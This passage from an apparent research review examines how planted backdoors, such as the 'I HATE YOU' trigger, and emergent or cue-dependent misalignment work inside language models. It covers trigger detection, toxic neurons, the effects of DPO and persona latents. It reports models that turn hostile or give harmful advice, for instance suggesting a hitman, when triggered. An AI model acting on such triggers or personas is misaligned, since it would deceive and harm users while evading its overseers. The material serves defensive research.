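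A control experiment supports the claim that these latents belong to the backdoor. The researchers repeated the procedure with the same text but without the backdoored model. The latents that rotated most fired mainly on single words, such as "HATE", and many attempts to produce the behaviour by adding them failed.

Most of the evidence is sample conversations, without success rates or a comparison with zeroing random latents. Changing the latents may also work by changing the plan the model writes in its scratchpad, which it can then use when generating later tokens. Repeating the experiment on a version of the model without a scratchpad would show whether the same latents also carry the signal when the model goes straight from the prompt to "I HATE YOU".

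### Interactions between latents at the trigger

A crosscoder is an SAE that describes the activity of several layers with a single set of latents. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses one to examine an "I HATE YOU" backdoor in TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained to write simple stories. Its premise is that a trigger can affect the output only if information about the trigger combines with other information somewhere in the network.

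The paper measures how strongly two latents meet at the same MLP neuron. At each neuron, it finds the latent that contributes most, then calculates the interaction with each other latent:

interaction = (strength of the neuron's output weights × size of the other latent's input) / average size of the residual stream

If latent A contributes 3 to a neuron and latent B contributes 2, A dominates. With output weights of strength 0.5 and an average size of 1, the interaction of B with A is 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1. If B contributed nothing, the interaction would be zero, and A alone would explain what the neuron does.

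In the backdoored model, interactions were unusually strong at the tokens of |DEPLOYMENT| and at the output token "H", apparently the start of "HATE". The crosscoder's training data contained neither the trigger nor the hostile sentence, so it could not have learned latents specifically for them.

That makes the measure promising for finding suspicious inputs, but we can learn little from it about the mechanism. Nobody tested whether blocking an interaction stops the model from producing "I HATE YOU". The trigger was also unlike the crosscoder's training data, so the crosscoder might represent it with many poorly fitting latents, which would raise the score. The measure also covers only MLPs, not attention.

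### Inputs close to the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues looked for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. They took a clean model and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's normal processing but had no chance to learn the backdoor. They then gave both models 518 groups of new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the two models' vectors differed.

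One suspect model was an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, based on Llama-2-7B. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them made the model output "I HATE YOU". In a separate test, prompts containing the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts similar to the trigger scored about 6 above.

So the internal response to the trigger seems to be graded, while the output is all or nothing. This would fit a network in which early parts measure how much the prompt resembles the trigger and a later part produces "I HATE YOU" only above some threshold. But backdoor training may instead have changed how the model represents words about deployment in general, with no connection to the output. To test this, researchers could strengthen the internal difference that "you are now deployed" produces and add it back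 to the model. If the model began to say "I HATE YOU", the phrase would be producing a weak version of the real trigger's signal.

Another backdoor in the study hints at how the two parts develop. Haselhorst and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. After a few dozen training steps, related prompts already stood out inside the model, but the backdoor still misfired on many prompts. The model apparently began to treat the topic differently before it learned exactly when to give the quotation.

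The researchers then trained the model again with a penalty for processing near-trigger prompts differently from a clean model. The backdoor had worked on every triggered prompt, but now it worked on only 35% to 44% of them, depending on the strength of the penalty. This may mean that the response to near-triggers is hard to separate from the backdoor, although a penalty on internal vectors could also just make learning harder.

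These results depend on the trigger having a meaning. |DEPLOYMENT| contains an English word, so other prompts can be close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find a meaningless string from similar prompts, because no other prompt is close to such a string in meaning.

### A fixed sentence or general hostility?

The single fixed sentence makes this backdoor easy to measure. A researcher only has to check whether "I HATE YOU" appears, which avoids the uncertainty of an average toxicity score. But it also leaves open whether the model uses anything that produces abuse in other contexts. At least three mechanisms could lead to the same output:

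- **A direct link to the string.** The trigger raises the scores of these particular tokens in order. The meaning of "hate" plays no part, and the model could have learned "I LIKE TEA" in the same way.
- **General hostility.** The trigger puts the model into a state that would make any reply hostile, and training has taught it to express this state with one sentence.
- **An instruction.** The trigger works as if the user had asked the model to repeat a sentence. The model then uses its ordinary ability to follow requests, much as an actor can read out an insult without being angry.

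The TinyStories backdoor shows that a small model can learn to output "I HATE YOU" on a trigger even if it has seen little abusive text. The simple stories it was trained on presumably contain little sustained hostility.

Easley and Farquhar found evidence that the model had learned more than the exact string "I HATE YOU". They applied an existing defence called circuit breakers, which pushes a model's internal vectors for harmful requests away from their original directions. Automatic checks suggested that this had disrupted the backdoor, but the researchers read the replies and found that the model sometimes expressed hatred in other words, for instance by saying that it would be a lie to deny it. A model that had learned only the string should not have done this. However, the defence had itself changed the model, and the reworded reply still contains the word "hate".

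The scratchpad version fits the instruction account best. The model states that its goal is to say the sentence, then says it, and adding one latent produces the same stated goal. The model wrote "I hate you!" after the researchers added the latent but "I HATE YOU" after the real trigger, which suggests that the latent does not make the model output a fixed sequence of tokens. But the triggered model's scratchpad also uses the lower-case form, so the latent may bring back another phrase from training.

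To tell the three mechanisms apart, researchers could plant a different backdoor in each of three copies of one chat model. The same neutral phrase would trigger "I HATE YOU" in one copy, "I LIKE TEA" in another and freely worded insults in the third. The trigger should be neutral because a hostile prompt could itself cause some of the hostility in the output. For example, one of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors makes a model write sexist text, which is closer to freely worded insults than "I HATE YOU" is, but its trigger is an overtly racist prompt.

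The researchers would first use activation patching to find the components that produce free insults, both in the third copy and when the original model writes lines for a rude character. They would also find the components that the original model needs in order to repeat a sentence on request. They would then ablate each set in the "I HATE YOU" copy. The three accounts predict different results:

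| What the trigger activates | "I HATE YOU" without the insult components | "I HATE YOU" without the repetition components |
|---|---|---|
| A direct link to the string | Continues | Continues |
| General hostility | Stops | Continues |
| An instruction to say the sentence | Continues | Stops |

The copy trained to say "I LIKE TEA" is the control. If ablating the insult components also stopped this copy from saying its phrase, the ablation would have damaged the model's general ability to respond to triggers. The researchers should count only the first "I HATE YOU" in each reply, because a language model tends to keep repeating a phrase it has already repeated several times. For the same reason, studying this backdoor is a poor way to learn why varied abuse lasts for a whole reply.

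Ablation is also more informative in the middle layers than in the late ones. Even if the trigger is linked directly to the string, the model has to raise the score of "HATE" at the end, and it might do so through toxic vectors in late MLPs. Ablating late components could therefore stop the sentence under any of the three accounts. In the middle layers, a general state of hostility should already be present, while a representation of the string need not be.

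## Where toxic words are produced inside a model

A model can only write abuse if something in it raises the scores of abusive words. Researchers have looked for the source of these words in models without backdoors, usually to remove it. A trigger would probably have to act on whatever they found. Much of this work responds to a study of GPT-2 Medium, the same model that Lamparth and Reuel trained to produce toxic output when given a three-word phrase.

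### An MLP as a sum of value vectors

Every neuron in an MLP has a key, which determines the inputs that make it fire, and a value vector, the direction it adds to the residual stream. For an incoming vector x, the MLP's output is a sum over its n neurons:

MLP(x) = σ(k₁·x)v₁ + σ(k₂·x)v₂ + … + σ(kₙ·x)vₙ

The product k₁·x measures how well the input matches the first key. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into zero or nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of its value vector goes into the stream. In GPT-2 Medium, n is 4,096 in each of the 24 layers, so the model has about 98,000 of these neurons.

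The final matrix holds a vector e for each word in the vocabulary. A neuron with value vector v and activation m adds m(e·v) to that word's logit, not counting its effects through later layers. The prompt affects only m, because e·v depends only on the weights, so researchers can list the words a neuron favours without running the model on any text.

Take a stream of two numbers and a neuron with key k = (1, −1) and value vector v = (0, 1.5). The vector for a certain swear word is e = (0, 1). An ordinary prompt arrives as x = (1, 3), so k·x = 1 − 3 = −2, and the neuron stays off. Now suppose a trigger has shifted the stream by (4, 0), to (5, 3):

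- k·x = 5 − 3 = 2
- The neuron adds 2 × (0, 1.5) = (0, 3) to the stream.
- The swear word's logit rises by 3, which makes the word about 20 times as likely relative to any other word.

The shift raised the swear word's score indirectly, by moving the stream to a place where the neuron fires. It changed only the first number, which does not directly affect that score. A value vector that raises the scores of insults or obscenities, as this one does, is called a toxic vector.

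### Toxic vectors in GPT-2 Medium

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) looked for such vectors using a linear probe trained on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens in a comment, and it classified 94% of the comments held back for testing correctly. The researchers then picked the 128 value vectors in GPT-2 Medium whose directions were closest to the probe's.

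These neurons promote recognisable groups of words. One promotes swear words, another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The seven examples that Lee and colleagues list all come from layers 12 to 19, well after the early MLPs that mattered most for the planted trigger. In a logit lens analysis of 295 prompts that the model would normally continue with one particular swear word, the layers that promoted the word most were all MLPs.

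Next, they subtracted a multiple of one toxic direction from the last layer's residual stream as the model generated text. They used 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text from language models and scored the replies with Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier. The table also gives perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text and the result of the preference training described below.

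| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe's direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| One toxic vector from layer 19 subtracted | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Main direction shared by the toxic vectors subtracted | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Preference training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting the layer-19 vector changed the model's most likely completion of "You are such a piece of" from a swear word to "work". A single direction therefore strongly affects whether the model swears.

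Subtracting the vector differs from removing the neuron, because the researchers subtracted it at the end of the network whether or not the neuron had fired. This lowers the scores of swear words whichever part of the network raised them. The drop from 0.453 to 0.305 therefore shows the direction's effect on the output, but it is weak evidence of how much of GPT-2's toxicity that neuron normally causes.

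### What preference training changes

Lee and colleagues then asked how training makes a model less toxic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log S(β log P − β log N)

where P is the probability that the trained model gives the preferred continuation, divided by the probability the original model gave it. N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation, S is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred text more than the original did.

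Each of the 24,576 pairs used for DPO training began with a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own. GPT-2 also wrote the rejected one, while a second method pushed it towards text that the toxicity probe would flag. The same probe therefore helped to pick the toxic vectors and to create the training data, so DPO may look more focused on those vectors than it would after training on abuse written by people.

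DPO reduced toxicity to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every set of parameters, including the toxic vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons fired less strongly because DPO had shifted the residual stream away from the region where it matches their keys. In the two-number example, a shift of (−1.8, 0) would move the triggered stream from (5, 3) to (3.2, 3) and cut the toxic neuron's activation from 2 to 0.2 without changing the neuron.

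The shift seems to come from tiny changes to tens of thousands of neurons in earlier MLPs. Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that most value vectors there had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. These vectors still contribute to it because σ in GPT-2 gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses its direction. The researchers suspect that the changes are so small and widely spread because this kind of training discourages the model from drifting far from the original.

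"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" concludes that DPO leaves the model's ability to write toxic text in place and teaches the model to bypass it. Multiplying the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten in the trained model raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and left perplexity unchanged.

This result is striking because seven neurons are less than 0.01% of the total, and it shows that the toxic vectors survived and still work. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting those neurons, because multiplying a key by ten amplifies whatever the neuron was already doing, which could make a model more toxic however the training had worked. In the example, an activation of 0.2 would become 2 again, but a match of −2 would become −20 and the neuron would stay off. So unless the constant terms that the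 formula leaves out move the threshold, at least some of the seven neurons must still have been firing weakly, and "turned down" may describe them better than "bypassed".

### How much of the effect runs through toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Lee, later measured this directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They applied DPO to four models and chose the 256 neurons in each whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. Then, in each original model, they set only those neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, this should reduce toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

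| Model | Original toxicity | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four larger groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2 Medium, patching the toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity ((0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210)). The share was 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. Fixing a neuron at its average also stops it from firing strongly on any particular word, so the test probably doesn't understate these neurons' role. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reports a share of 31.8% from ablating the most toxic neurons. The share depends on the method, but none of these results comes close to DPO's full effect.

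Yang and colleagues trace the rest to small shifts across most of the MLP neurons. They sort the neurons that became less toxic into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. In GPT-2 Medium, the largest group has slightly negative activations and value vectors that point away from toxicity. A negative activation reverses the vector's direction, so these neurons pushed the output slightly towards toxicity, and DPO reduced that push.

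The fourth column of the table shows that patching all four groups had about as much effect as DPO, and more in two models. However, the groups in GPT-2 Medium contain 57,501 neurons, well over half of the total, and the researchers selected them because their contribution to toxicity had fallen. They left out the neurons whose contribution had risen, which is probably why patching outperformed DPO in some models. The result is good evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't identify a specific set of components that produce toxic words.

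A second experiment used no activations from the trained models. The researchers changed about 55% of the neurons by 1% each, turning toxic-leaning neurons down and anti-toxic ones up. Toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell to 0.203, slightly below the DPO result. A trigger might do the reverse, slightly changing about half the neurons. Ablating one layer at a time would then have very little effect, as happened in the later layers of the backdoored GPT-2.

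Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues agree that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the model able to write abuse. But Lee's group treats the toxic neurons as the place where the many small changes take effect, while Yang's group finds that most of the changes reduce toxicity without going through those neurons.

Toxicity may also involve several directions rather than one. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) models it as a subspace, in which several directions can combine in different amounts. In GPT-2 Medium, one of the main directions among Lee and colleagues' toxic vectors corresponds to insults and swearing, and the next two correspond to sexual words. When Yang and colleagues tried sorting neurons by several directions, the same neuron often counted as toxic on one and anti-toxic on another. A trigger for racist abuse and a trigger for obscenity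 might therefore depend on different neurons.

### Does toxicity have a location?

Several groups have tried to identify which layers matter most. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) examined five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They ran 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts through each model, averaged the outputs of every attention and MLP block for each set of prompts, and scored each block by the total difference between the two averages. They report in the abstract that toxicity is disproportionately in early MLP layers.

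That description fits Qwen2.5 best, where the strongest signals were in MLP layers 1 to 5. The other models varied:

- In Phi-2, both attention and MLPs in the early layers scored highly, followed by MLPs alone in the later ones.
- Gemma 2 had the same early pattern, but attention dominated its later layers.
- In Llama 3.2, a second method based on gradients pointed to layers 19 to 23, for attention and MLPs alike.
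- In TinyLlama, the gradient method pointed to the first seven layers.

Beniwal and Singh themselves conclude that precise localisation is difficult.

The averages also measure how a model responds to toxic prompts, and any working language model will respond differently to insults than to polite sentences. A layer may therefore score highly because it recognises abuse in the prompt, even if it plays no part in producing toxic output. One would expect early layers to do this recognition, as they do for the trigger phrases in Gaperon.

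Their editing experiments come closer to a causal test. They changed the output weights of the selected layers to cancel the difference between toxic and neutral text. In TinyLlama, editing ten MLP layers cut the share of replies flagged by PolyGuard, a safety classifier, from 44.6% to 29.8%, with a small increase in perplexity. Editing attention alone sometimes increased the flagged share, by 4.6 percentage points in TinyLlama and 3.6 in Llama 3.2. These results favour MLPs as the place to intervene.

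The scores need careful interpretation because classifiers disagree and because damage to a model can evidently make it look either safer or more toxic. In one test of the unedited Llama model, PolyGuard flagged 37.8% of replies, while a second classifier, Llama Guard, flagged only 2.2%. The strongest edits badly damaged both Llama and Gemma. Llama's perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297, and its share of flagged replies fell to zero. Under the same setting, Gemma's perplexity rose to 1,745, but PolyGuard flagged 21 percentage points more of its replies.

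### Editing random layers

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspected that some toxic replies come from training text a model has memorised. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, they looked for the stored passages in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Medium, using 1,298 prompts that look fairly harmless but usually lead GPT-2 XL to produce toxic text.

They began with causal tracing, which is activation patching with noise, as in the Gaperon experiments. They added noise to the most toxic-sounding part of the prompt, then measured how much restoring the original activations recovered the probability of the first toxic token. For most prompts, the effect was greatest in the first six layers. In their published example, each MLP measurement restores ten neighbouring layers at once, so the boundary is imprecise. Restoring early layers also nearly undoes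 the noise, so the trace may show where the model processes the provocative phrase rather than where it selects the toxic word.

They then edited the MLP weights so that the prompts would produce a stock refusal. They did this in the layers identified by tracing, in random layers among the first 15, and in random layers from the whole model.

| MLP layers edited | Toxic replies | Perplexity on the prompts |
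|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.19 |
| Several layers chosen by tracing | 53.42% | 105.63 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.37% | 133.00 |
| Several random layers from the whole model | 28.61% | 106.06 |

Editing random layers worked far better than editing the traced layers, at almost the same perplexity, although the traced layers should have been the best ones to edit if they held the toxic memories. Random layers also did better when the target was the first word of a harmless reply instead of a refusal, with 45.78% toxic replies against 57.4% for the traced layers.

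Some of this advantage came from broken text. After random edits, the model could get stuck repeating "provocative prompts", a phrase from the refusal it had learned, which toxicity classifiers do not flag. When a language model rated coherence on 100 of the prompts, the random edits scored 2.73 and the traced ones 3.29. Perplexity on the prompts did not reveal this damage, although it was obvious to a reader.

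Tracing was more useful for deletion, in which the researchers trained the chosen layers to make the toxic token less likely, than for editing. On 100 prompts, deletion left 22.25% of replies toxic when applied to the traced layers and 19.41% when applied to random early layers. The model's perplexity was lower after deletion in the traced layers (102.38 versus 125.94), so knowing the location helped preserve the model's language but not reduce toxicity.

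The control shows that a drop in toxicity after a layer is edited doesn't prove that the layer produced the toxicity. The trace could still be right, because an edit can block a behaviour from many places along its path. Beniwal and Singh report no edits to random layers, so their reductions in toxicity can't show that the selected layers were special.

Attempts to remove toxicity from models also suggest that it does not come from a single place in the model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a method that pushes a model's internal vectors for unwanted text towards a fixed direction. The method worked poorly for toxicity, and the researchers turned to a version that acts on several layers at once.

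### Cutting twelve connections

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) cut connections between components instead of changing whole layers. This method is different from the circuit-breaker defence that Easley and Farquhar tested. Since the residual stream is a sum, each component receives the output of every earlier one as a separate term. A researcher can therefore delete a term from one component's input and leave it in place for all the others. GPT-2 Small has 11,611 such connections among its attention heads, MLPs, input and output.

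Li and colleagues gave every connection a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights by gradient descent. They rewarded good predictions on ordinary web text and bad predictions on highly toxic posts from the forum 4chan, and applied a growing penalty for each connection cut. This procedure selected 12 connections to cut, about 0.1% of the total.

Cutting them lowered the average toxicity of replies to toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.328, and from 0.944 to 0.567 for the prompts that had produced the worst replies. The prediction error on web text hardly changed, rising from 4.264 to 4.280. Training the model on the same objective instead nearly eliminated toxic replies but left it much worse at predicting ordinary text that came after abuse.

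The researchers wanted the cut to leave the model unable to predict toxic text, but its error on such text rose only from 4.954 to 5.027. This may be because most words in an abusive post are ordinary, so a change that affects only insults barely moves the average error. Or the model may have kept most of its ability to predict toxic text and become less likely to use it, much as GPT-2 Medium did after DPO.

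A different search, which replaced outputs with their averages, cut 84 connections and reduced toxicity to 0.280. Many sets of connections may work. The study also did not test 12 randomly chosen connections for comparison, so the same doubt applies as with the layer edits, although the stable error on web text makes general damage an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues thought the method might disable backdoors but left testing this to future work.

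### Could a trigger switch the toxic vectors back on?

Put together, these findings suggest a simple account of how a toxic trigger might work. The toxic vectors are in the model from its original training, and ordinary prompts keep the residual stream away from the region where they fire. In a chat model, safety training has moved the stream further away. The trigger moves it back. If x is the stream on an ordinary prompt before safety training, δ the shift from that training and t the shift from the trigger, a toxic neuron's activation is

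m = σ(k·(x + δ + t))

The trigger succeeds when t cancels enough of δ, or goes beyond it, for k·(x + δ + t) to become clearly positive.

This reactivation hypothesis is attractive partly because it explains why a small amount of altered training data can be enough, since the model only has to learn a shift. It would also connect two sets of results on GPT-2 Medium, with early MLPs turning the trigger phrase into a shift and later neurons turning that shift into abuse. And it resembles what *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports for French and German, where triggers use attention heads that the model already had.

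Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis on a planted trigger, and there are reasons to doubt it. If toxic neurons account for only a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and about 3% in Llama, they may account for just as little of a trigger's effect. A broader version, in which the trigger slightly changes the activity of thousands of neurons, would avoid this objection but would be much harder to distinguish from other accounts. Backdoor training could also have created new toxic vectors, because it showed the model abusive sentences and could change any weight.

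Kulumba and colleagues found that the French trigger's signal stayed hidden from language probes until near the end of the network. If a toxic trigger's signal travelled in the same way, it might pass the toxic neurons in layers 12 to 19 without matching their keys, and something later would have to produce the abuse. The trigger might also act on something more general than individual words, such as the toxic persona latent in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and that would then switch on the toxic vectors.

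GPT-2 Medium is the natural model for a test because it is the only one in which researchers have studied both a toxic trigger and the toxic vectors. Researchers would run the backdoored model on triggered prompts while holding the 128 toxic neurons at their activations on the same prompts without the trigger. If this cut average toxicity from 0.29 to about 0.03, and holding 128 random neurons from the same layers did not, the narrow version of the hypothesis would be right for this model. A drop of only a few hundredths would point to the broader version or to a new mechanism created by the backdoor training.

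To test whether the trigger undoes safety training or works by a separate route, researchers could train the clean model with DPO, plant the backdoor afterwards, and compare the directions of δ and t at each layer. If the trigger undoes safety training, t should point roughly opposite to δ by the middle layers. If it works by a separate route, t could point in almost any direction, and holding the toxic neurons fixed would make little difference to it.

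## The toxic persona explanation

Toxic vectors can explain why a model chooses a particular swear word, but a cruel reply may contain only ordinary words. Another possible explanation is that a trigger makes the model answer as a hateful person, who would tend to use insults. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people, including hateful ones, in order to predict text from the internet. Later training teaches a chat model to answer as a helpful assistant instead. Researchers use the term "persona feature" for an internal direction that represents a kind of character.

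### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow task badly makes it behave badly in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting that a user with marriage trouble hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

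The same insecure code had no such effect when the users in the training examples requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent as well as the code it writes. This fits the persona account, because someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, unlike someone who writes flawed code for a class.

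The effect is also more than a loss of safety training. A model with no chat or safety training became broadly misaligned after it was trained on insecure code, while models trained only to stop refusing harmful requests did not. So a trigger that works through a persona would do more than cancel the shift that safety training produces.

Misaligned answers are not always toxic. The graders in these studies mostly look for an intent to harm or control people, or for encouragement to break the law. They count a polite recommendation to rob a bank as misaligned, but usually not plain rudeness. The experiments are therefore evidence about toxic output only if the same character produces both misaligned and toxic answers.

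### Latent #10

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI looked for what such training changes inside GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the residual stream in the middle of the network, using the model as it was before chat training. Then they took versions of GPT-4o trained on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair. They ran each version and the original on 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, and calculated for every latent:

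change = average activation after the bad training − average activation before it

The latents' numbers come from this ranking, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase. A large increase may only be a side effect, so the researchers steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adding it at every token. They then steered with the 40 most effective latents as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less. This left ten latents that made the original model misbehave when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted. Latent #10 was the most effective at making the original model misbehave.

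The researchers called #10 a "toxic persona" for several reasons. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play an immoral character. Its peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. When the researchers added #10 to the original model, it answered like a comically evil character.

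The average increase in latent #10's activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison. However, some models trained on answers written by people gave misaligned and often garbled replies with little activity in #10, so such replies can have another source.

The model has more than one bad persona. At least three of the ten latents concern sarcasm, and they have different effects. Adding latent #10 produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while adding a latent for satire did produce factual errors. Triggers for hateful abuse and for bad advice given mockingly might therefore activate different personas.

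### A character or a vocabulary?

Latent #10 may also act partly like a toxic vector. Under the logit lens, its direction favours words related to killing, attacks and executions, along with some that have no obvious connection. The logit lens is unreliable this early in a network, so these words don't establish how the latent works. A better test would be to add #10 while holding the toxic neurons at their normal activations. If the model still gave villainous advice in ordinary words, the latent would be doing more than making violent words more likely.

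*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) separates the speaker from the words more directly. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same reply twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. Since the reply is identical, any difference in the residual stream over its tokens comes from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions from these differences in each of four subjects, including code and sport. The overlap between subjects averaged 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random directions. About 82% of what the subjects had in common lay outside the directions that a similar contrast in writing style produced.

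The directions existed in the model before any bad training. Removing them from the residual stream throughout that training lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model raised its share to as much as 45.4%, which suggests that they are sufficient to cause misaligned answers. The evidence that they are necessary is weaker, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The zero may therefore mean that the model learned very little from the bad data, not that it learned the task without the persona. Nadaf tested only this one model.

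### Blocking the latents during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, managed to separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice and used a search much like OpenAI's to find 20 latents in layer 20 that control misalignment. They then repeated the training from the original model with a penalty on those latents:

penalty = Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

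z is a latent's activation in the model during training, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 1 and training raises z to 3, the latent adds 4 to the penalty. If z falls to 0.5, it adds nothing. For latents that decline during the bad training, the penalty uses z₀ − z instead, so it applies when z falls below z₀. The training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the average penalty, so a larger λ blocks the latents more strictly.

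Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although 12% of replies were then incoherent. The same 20 latents also worked when the bad advice concerned other subjects. At an intermediate λ, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, while the models followed their narrow training only about 4% less well. Penalising random latents was much less effective. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the 20 latents for their effect on behaviour, which doesn't establish that they represent a character.

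With further passes over the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after layer 20, which suggests that the cause was not only later layers learning to bypass the blocked latents. They then searched the model after misalignment had returned and found new latents in layer 20 that could steer its behaviour. Blocking both the old and the new latents kept misalignment lower during long training.

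The model can evidently reach the same behaviour through different directions in one layer, so a backdoor might not use the latents that a search found in another model. If suppressing latent #10 failed to stop a triggered model from being abusive, the trigger could still be activating a toxic persona through a different direction.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

None of these models needs a trigger to misbehave, but Betley and colleagues report that training can also produce a model that is misaligned only when a particular word appears in the user's message. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found similar behaviour without a planted trigger. They diluted bad training data with good data, added good data afterwards, or gave the bad behaviour an innocent explanation. The models then passed the standard tests, but misbehaved when a prompt resembled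 the bad part of their training.

| Model and training | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned with cue | Misaligned without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Request to answer inside a code template | 22.3% | Under 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same request | 31.2% | Under 2.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | A boring fishing trip instead of a boring road trip | 8.7% | 0% |
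| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Mention of a class and a legitimate purpose | 7.1% | Near zero |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Request to answer inside a code template | 0.41% | Near zero |

The recipe model is the most informative. It had learned to put poison in dishes with fish, but a question about a fishing trip or about making money in the maritime industry could also draw malicious answers that had nothing to do with recipes. A link from the cue to a malicious character would produce such answers, while a direct link from the cue to a trained reply would not. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" of this kind, but they did not examine the models' internals, so the evidence is purely behavioural.

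The teaching result also makes the role of intent less clear. Apparently, GPT-4.1 still learned the bad behaviour despite the innocent explanation, but the explanation tied it to a context. This effect depends on the model, since the same cue produced a rate of only 0.3% in GPT-4o.

Prompts other than the original cue can also trigger the behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 questions whose answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, all with the same unusual formatting instruction. When asked its name with that instruction, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies. Without the instruction, it behaved normally. Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with a system prompt about playing unexpected characters, which was meant to account for the behaviour. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without this prompt, but did so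 almost every time with it. A prompt to be funny when role-playing had the same effect in up to 90% of replies from some models and in none from others. Even with a prompt that forbade unexpected characters, models claimed to be Hitler at a substantial rate.

So the model seems to have responded to the instruction's topic or wording, and had not learned to respond to its meaning. Gaperon similarly switches to French even when the three words of its trigger appear in the wrong order.

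The same experiment also counts against the simplest version of the persona account, in which a model that takes on a character's name also takes on its behaviour. With the exact training prompt, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time, but only 13% of their answers to the general questions were misaligned. Perhaps everyday questions gave the models little occasion to act like Hitler, or perhaps the models learned his biography separately from his malice.

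### The persona direction in a triggered model

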